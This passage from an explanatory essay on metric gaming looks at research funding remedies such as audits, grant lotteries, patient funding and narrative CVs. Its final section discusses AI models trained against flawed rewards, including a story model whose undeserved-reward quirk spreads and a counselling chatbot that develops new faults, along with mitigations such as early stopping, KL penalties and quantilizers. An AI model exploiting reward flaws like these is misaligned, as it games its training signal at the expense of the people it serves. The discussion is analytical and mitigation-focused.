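Writing more papers would still help a little, since it gives a person more to choose from. If the quality of a person's papers follows a normal distribution, the best three of ten are on average about 1.1 standard deviations above that person's mean, and the best three of a hundred are about 2.2 above it. Writing ten times as many papers therefore only about doubles the advantage, whereas it would raise a simple paper count tenfold.

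Candidates could also have an AI system write all three papers and then study the papers until they can answer any question about them. That would partly serve the committee's purpose, because the candidates would understand three new results. But the committee still wouldn't know whether the candidates can choose a good problem or have an original idea.

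## Attempts to make measures harder to game

A hiring committee that reads only a candidate's three best papers removes most of the reward for writing a hundred. Other ways to make gaming harder or less rewarding suit different kinds of failure. Audits and secrecy target people who exploit a score on purpose (adversarial Goodhart). Lotteries suit scores that are too noisy to separate good candidates (regressional Goodhart). Limits on optimisation stop people from pushing a score to extremes where it no longer works. Funders have tried lotteries and long-term grants and have published the results, but the case for most of the other remedies is still theoretical.

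### Secret, random and multiple measures

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends several strategies against gaming. These are the main four:

| Strategy | How it hinders gaming | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Entrants don't know which measure to raise | Nobody outside can check that decisions are fair, and people work out the measure over time |
| Randomisation | Chance decides which measures count, or how much | Rewards seem arbitrary and match the goal less closely |
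| Diversification | Entrants have to raise several measures at once | The system is harder to understand, and each measure needs its own protection |
| Judging after the fact | Evaluators choose the measures or weights once they have seen the work | Feedback comes late, and evaluators can favour their friends |

Secrecy works best for a measure that evaluators use once, such as an exam with new questions each year. The goal can't be secret, since students can't prepare without knowing which subject the exam covers. Manheim suggests limiting favouritism in after-the-fact judging by announcing all the possible measures beforehand and letting an uninvolved third party drop some later. Entrants who know that a measure may be dropped have less reason to game it.

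Diversifying its scores could have helped the foundation with the novelty prize, where ten papers with a ten-point exploit won every award. Suppose the foundation averaged five scores, each matching a paper's worth exactly except for its own weakness. The exploit would add only two points to a paper's average. Only about one of the ten winners would have it, and the winners' average worth would be about 3.2, compared with 3.4 under honest scoring. If the foundation instead picked one of the five scores at random after the deadline, it would get good winners four times in five and worthless ones one time in five, for an average worth of 2.7.

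Neither method helps if one trick raises all five scores. Real measures often overlap like this. In Italy, for example, self-citation could raise two of the three indicators. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using several measures without merging them into one score, and reading them alongside people's first-hand accounts. One of their examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. They give no figures on whether gaming fell.

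### Random audits

Suppose gaming a prize gains an entrant 10 units, but an entrant whom the funder catches loses the gain and pays a penalty of 40. If the funder catches gaming with probability p, it pays only while

10(1 − p) > 40p,

that is, while p is below 0.2. If audits always recognise gaming, the funder can therefore deter it by auditing one entrant in five.

This assumes that entrants know the odds and care only about their average gain, and that the funder can enforce the penalty and never punishes an honest entrant. It also assumes that audits detect gaming, which is the hardest condition to meet. If they detect only half of it, the funder has to audit 40% of entrants. If they detect less than a fifth, gaming pays even when the funder audits everyone. The plagiarism detector that missed all 36 disguised papers would not deter anyone who knew its record.

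Wrongly condemning honest entrants also weakens deterrence, because it makes honesty risky. If audits detect half of all gaming but also condemn one honest entrant in ten, the audit rate needed to deter gaming rises from 40% to about 48%, and each honest entrant loses 1.9 units on average.

The size of the penalty also matters, because cheats who lose only what they gained still come out ahead on average unless every case is audited. Someone who buys citations is in almost this position if Google just deletes them, since the only further loss is the purchase price. And a funder can't punish behaviour that breaks no rule, such as rewording an abstract to get a more favourable AI review.

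### Grant lotteries

In a partial lottery, a funder typically accepts the proposals that experts rate best, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest. If reviewers can't reliably rank the middle group, choosing among them at random loses little quality. It should also make gaming less rewarding, since a slightly higher score makes no difference within that group.

In a partial lottery, a slightly higher score still matters a great deal at the edges of the group entered in the draw. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) used real reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation to show that, under existing designs, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. Odds that rose gradually with the score would avoid such jumps.

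The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants by lottery since 2022. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% of applicants pass a quality check and enter the draw. The Academy reports an overall success rate of 19% for 2025–26, so an applicant who passes the check has roughly a one-in-three chance of a grant. An applicant who would otherwise just fail the check would still have a good reason to game it.

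Applications to the scheme have risen by about 70%. The share of awards held by researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change seems to come from who applied. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it needs more time to learn how the research turns out.

A German foundation for innovation in higher education draws lots before anyone reviews a proposal. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 the foundation received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500 of them, invited full proposals and funded 152. The paper estimates that this process used €4.2 million of people's time, compared with €13.1 million for ordinary peer review of full proposals.

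Women received 38% of the awards in 2022, before the lottery was introduced, and about 47% in each of the next two years. The foundation had run the 2022 round first-come, first-served, so these figures don't compare a lottery with ordinary review. The increases were also only just significant in one-sided tests. About half of the applicants preferred the lottery overall, but only 35% favoured it on fairness.

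An early draw should reduce the pressure on review scores, because only one applicant in twelve writes a full proposal. But short applications take little work, so people have a reason to submit several unless the funder limits the number, as STOC now does with papers.

Austria's 1000 Ideas programme gives up to €175,000 over two years for unusually risky research. Reviewers don't see the applicants' names, and a lottery decides between some of the proposals that a jury considers fundable. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that citations to the funded researchers' work varied more than under the same funder's standard grants. Winners' later work also combined fields in more unusual ways than unsuccessful applicants' work did. However, 1000 Ideas differs from standard grants in its size, anonymity and open acceptance of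 failure, so we can't credit these results to the lottery.

A fair lottery can't favour novel researchers, because it takes no account of anyone's record. It can only stop reviewers from applying their own preferences, such as a liking for famous applicants, to the final choice. Vingre and colleagues nevertheless credit the lottery they evaluated with favouring novelty. Among proposals in the draw, a one-standard-deviation increase in how unusually an applicant's earlier work had combined fields was associated with a 10.5-point higher chance of funding, and the same increase in citation impact with a 16-point lower chance. But the draw included few proposals, as they acknowledge, and the pattern is probably due to chance.

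None of these evaluations measured whether gaming declined, but surveys suggest that lotteries have little effect on how people apply. Vingre and colleagues cite a survey about New Zealand's Explorer Grants, in which 69% of respondents said the lottery hadn't changed their approach to the application and 75% said it hadn't changed the time they spent. Most Austrian respondents also reported little effect, though many unsuccessful applicants hadn't known about the lottery. Among those who gave an opinion, 81% of winners and 57% of unsuccessful applicants considered the lottery an acceptable way to award these grants.

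Lotteries can also show what the money achieves. Winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by luck, so comparing them amounts to a randomised trial. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers in a New Zealand lottery for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the losers' rate (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received citations at 1.06 times the losers' rate (95% interval 0.79 to 1.43). The sample was too small to rule out a substantial benefit or harm, and papers and citations may not measure what the grants were meant to achieve.

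### Funding that tolerates early failure

A funder can also wait longer before judging. This worked in Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand game, and Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) looked for the same effect in biomedical research by comparing scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with scientists who relied mainly on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

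A typical National Institutes of Health project grant lasted three to five years, was tied to specific results, and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded people instead of projects, usually for five years at first, and typically renewed their funding at least once. At each review, scientists submitted only their five most notable papers, so they had little reason to pad the list. The first review was also lenient. Achievements in the previous term predicted who would pass the second review, but not the first.

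The study began with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. Removing people with no close counterpart in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. The researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment, then compared how much each group's output changed.

HHMI appointment was associated with 39% more papers, 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations, and 97% more in the top 1%. The keywords of the HHMI scientists' later papers also overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier work, which suggests that they had changed direction. The two groups' output was similar for the first three years and diverged only after four or five, so a funder that evaluated the programme after three years would have concluded that it had failed.

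HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues see this as evidence of risk-taking. But the scientists published 39% more papers overall, so we would expect about the same increase in these poor performers even if they took no extra risks. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different statistical methods. The near doubling of top papers is harder to explain by volume alone.

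The study's main weakness is that HHMI picked people it expected to do outstanding work, and their output was already high in the years just before appointment. The weighting adjusts for factors such as earlier high-impact papers and NIH funding, but not for promise that only the selection committee could see. Prize winners with the same publication record may have had less of that promise.

HHMI scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) notes that it is unclear how much of the change in direction the extra money explains. The results are therefore encouraging for patient funding, but they don't isolate the effect of patience. Azoulay and colleagues don't know how easily the programme could expand beyond a small group of exceptional scientists, or at what cost.

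### Replacing counts with judgement

Some reformers want to stop rewarding counts. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which began at a meeting of journal editors and publishers in 2012, asks institutions not to judge individual papers or scientists by a journal's impact factor. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), founded in 2022, agree to rely mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre and numbers used to support it.

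Candidates gain nothing by buying citations if the committee judging them ignores citation counts. It's harder to establish whether committees do ignore the counts, and whether they make better choices when they do. One common reform is the narrative CV, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose instead of relying on a list of publications. UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025), from Britain's main public research funder, describes a project to combine data from existing studies of these CVs. It says that rigorous evaluation is lacking and that many of the studies are small. The known faults of counting still support such reforms more than any evidence that judgement works better.

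Critics object that judgement can be biased and that people can game it too. Manheim warns that people who depend on their colleagues' ratings may flatter them or try to look busy, and may undermine one another if only a few can win. A language model can help any applicant write an impressive narrative. Experts also disagree a great deal, as the weak correlation between human reviewers' scores showed, so a candidate's result may depend on who is on the panel.

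Hiding applicants' names should reduce one source of bias. In the Austrian evaluation, 97% of winners and 85% of unsuccessful applicants found anonymity acceptable for the programme. But reviewers can sometimes work out who an applicant is. One reviewer said that only seven other people could do the same kind of work, and had twice tried to guess who an applicant was and succeeded once.

Anonymity also conflicts with narrative CVs, which give reviewers more of the applicant's history. A funder could use both by judging the idea anonymously first and looking at the applicant's record later. Vingre and colleagues suggest something similar, with reviewers checking feasibility at a later stage. Manheim favours combining numbers with human judgement, and says organisations can often use measures for feedback without attaching rewards. For example, an organisation might discuss a low count with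 a researcher instead of denying them a promotion.

### Limiting optimisation

Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a set standard instead of for every extra point. This removes the incentive to push a measure to extremes, but the standard can itself become a target, as it did for the Chinese companies that stopped at six patents. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours, which airlines may treat as targets.

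AI developers can similarly stop training before a flawed reward does too much damage. The timing doesn't have to be exact, because by OpenAI's formula for the training loop, stopping at a distance 30% short of the peak or 30% past it loses only about 5% of the possible gain. But the developer needs a separate measure of quality to find the peak, and for creative writing this usually means paying people to read samples. If the reward favours a fault from the first step, early stopping can limit how common the fault becomes but can't prevent it.

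Another approach penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The developer subtracts w × D from the average reward, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model and w is a weight. The best the model can then do is to multiply each story's original probability by

e^(r/w),

where r is the story's reward, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

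Suppose one story in a thousand has a quirk that earns three undeserved points. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the quirk spreads to 96% of stories, compared with only 2% at a weight of 1. But the stronger penalty also limits real improvement. If the original stories' quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward otherwise measures it exactly, average quality rises by 3.3 points with the weaker penalty and by 1 point with the stronger one. The penalty also does little against faults that are already common. If one story in ten originally has the quirk, it spreads to 69% of them even with a weight of 1.

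A third option is to choose at random from the best candidates. Thomas and Uminsky describe a 2016 proposal of this kind, called a *quantilizer*. A simple version would draw the novelty prize's ten winners at random from the top hundred papers. This protects the prize because the ten papers with the exploit can make up at most a tenth of that hundred. But if one in a hundred of all the papers contained the exploit, all ten winners could have it. Thomas and Uminsky point out that the method gives up some performance and depends on knowing which ordinary choices are safe.

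Developers can also collect ratings of the model's latest work and retrain the reward model on them. Similarly, the penalties for story-writing grew to include new rules as new faults appeared. Unlike the other limits, these updates correct the measure itself, but only for faults that someone has noticed. The counselling chatbot trained on a corrected reward model developed new faults. Fresh ratings also can't correct a preference built into the old reward model if the raters share it. Manheim sees a similar problem with new sources of data about people, which can prevent gaming for a while but may have flaws that are harder to foresee.
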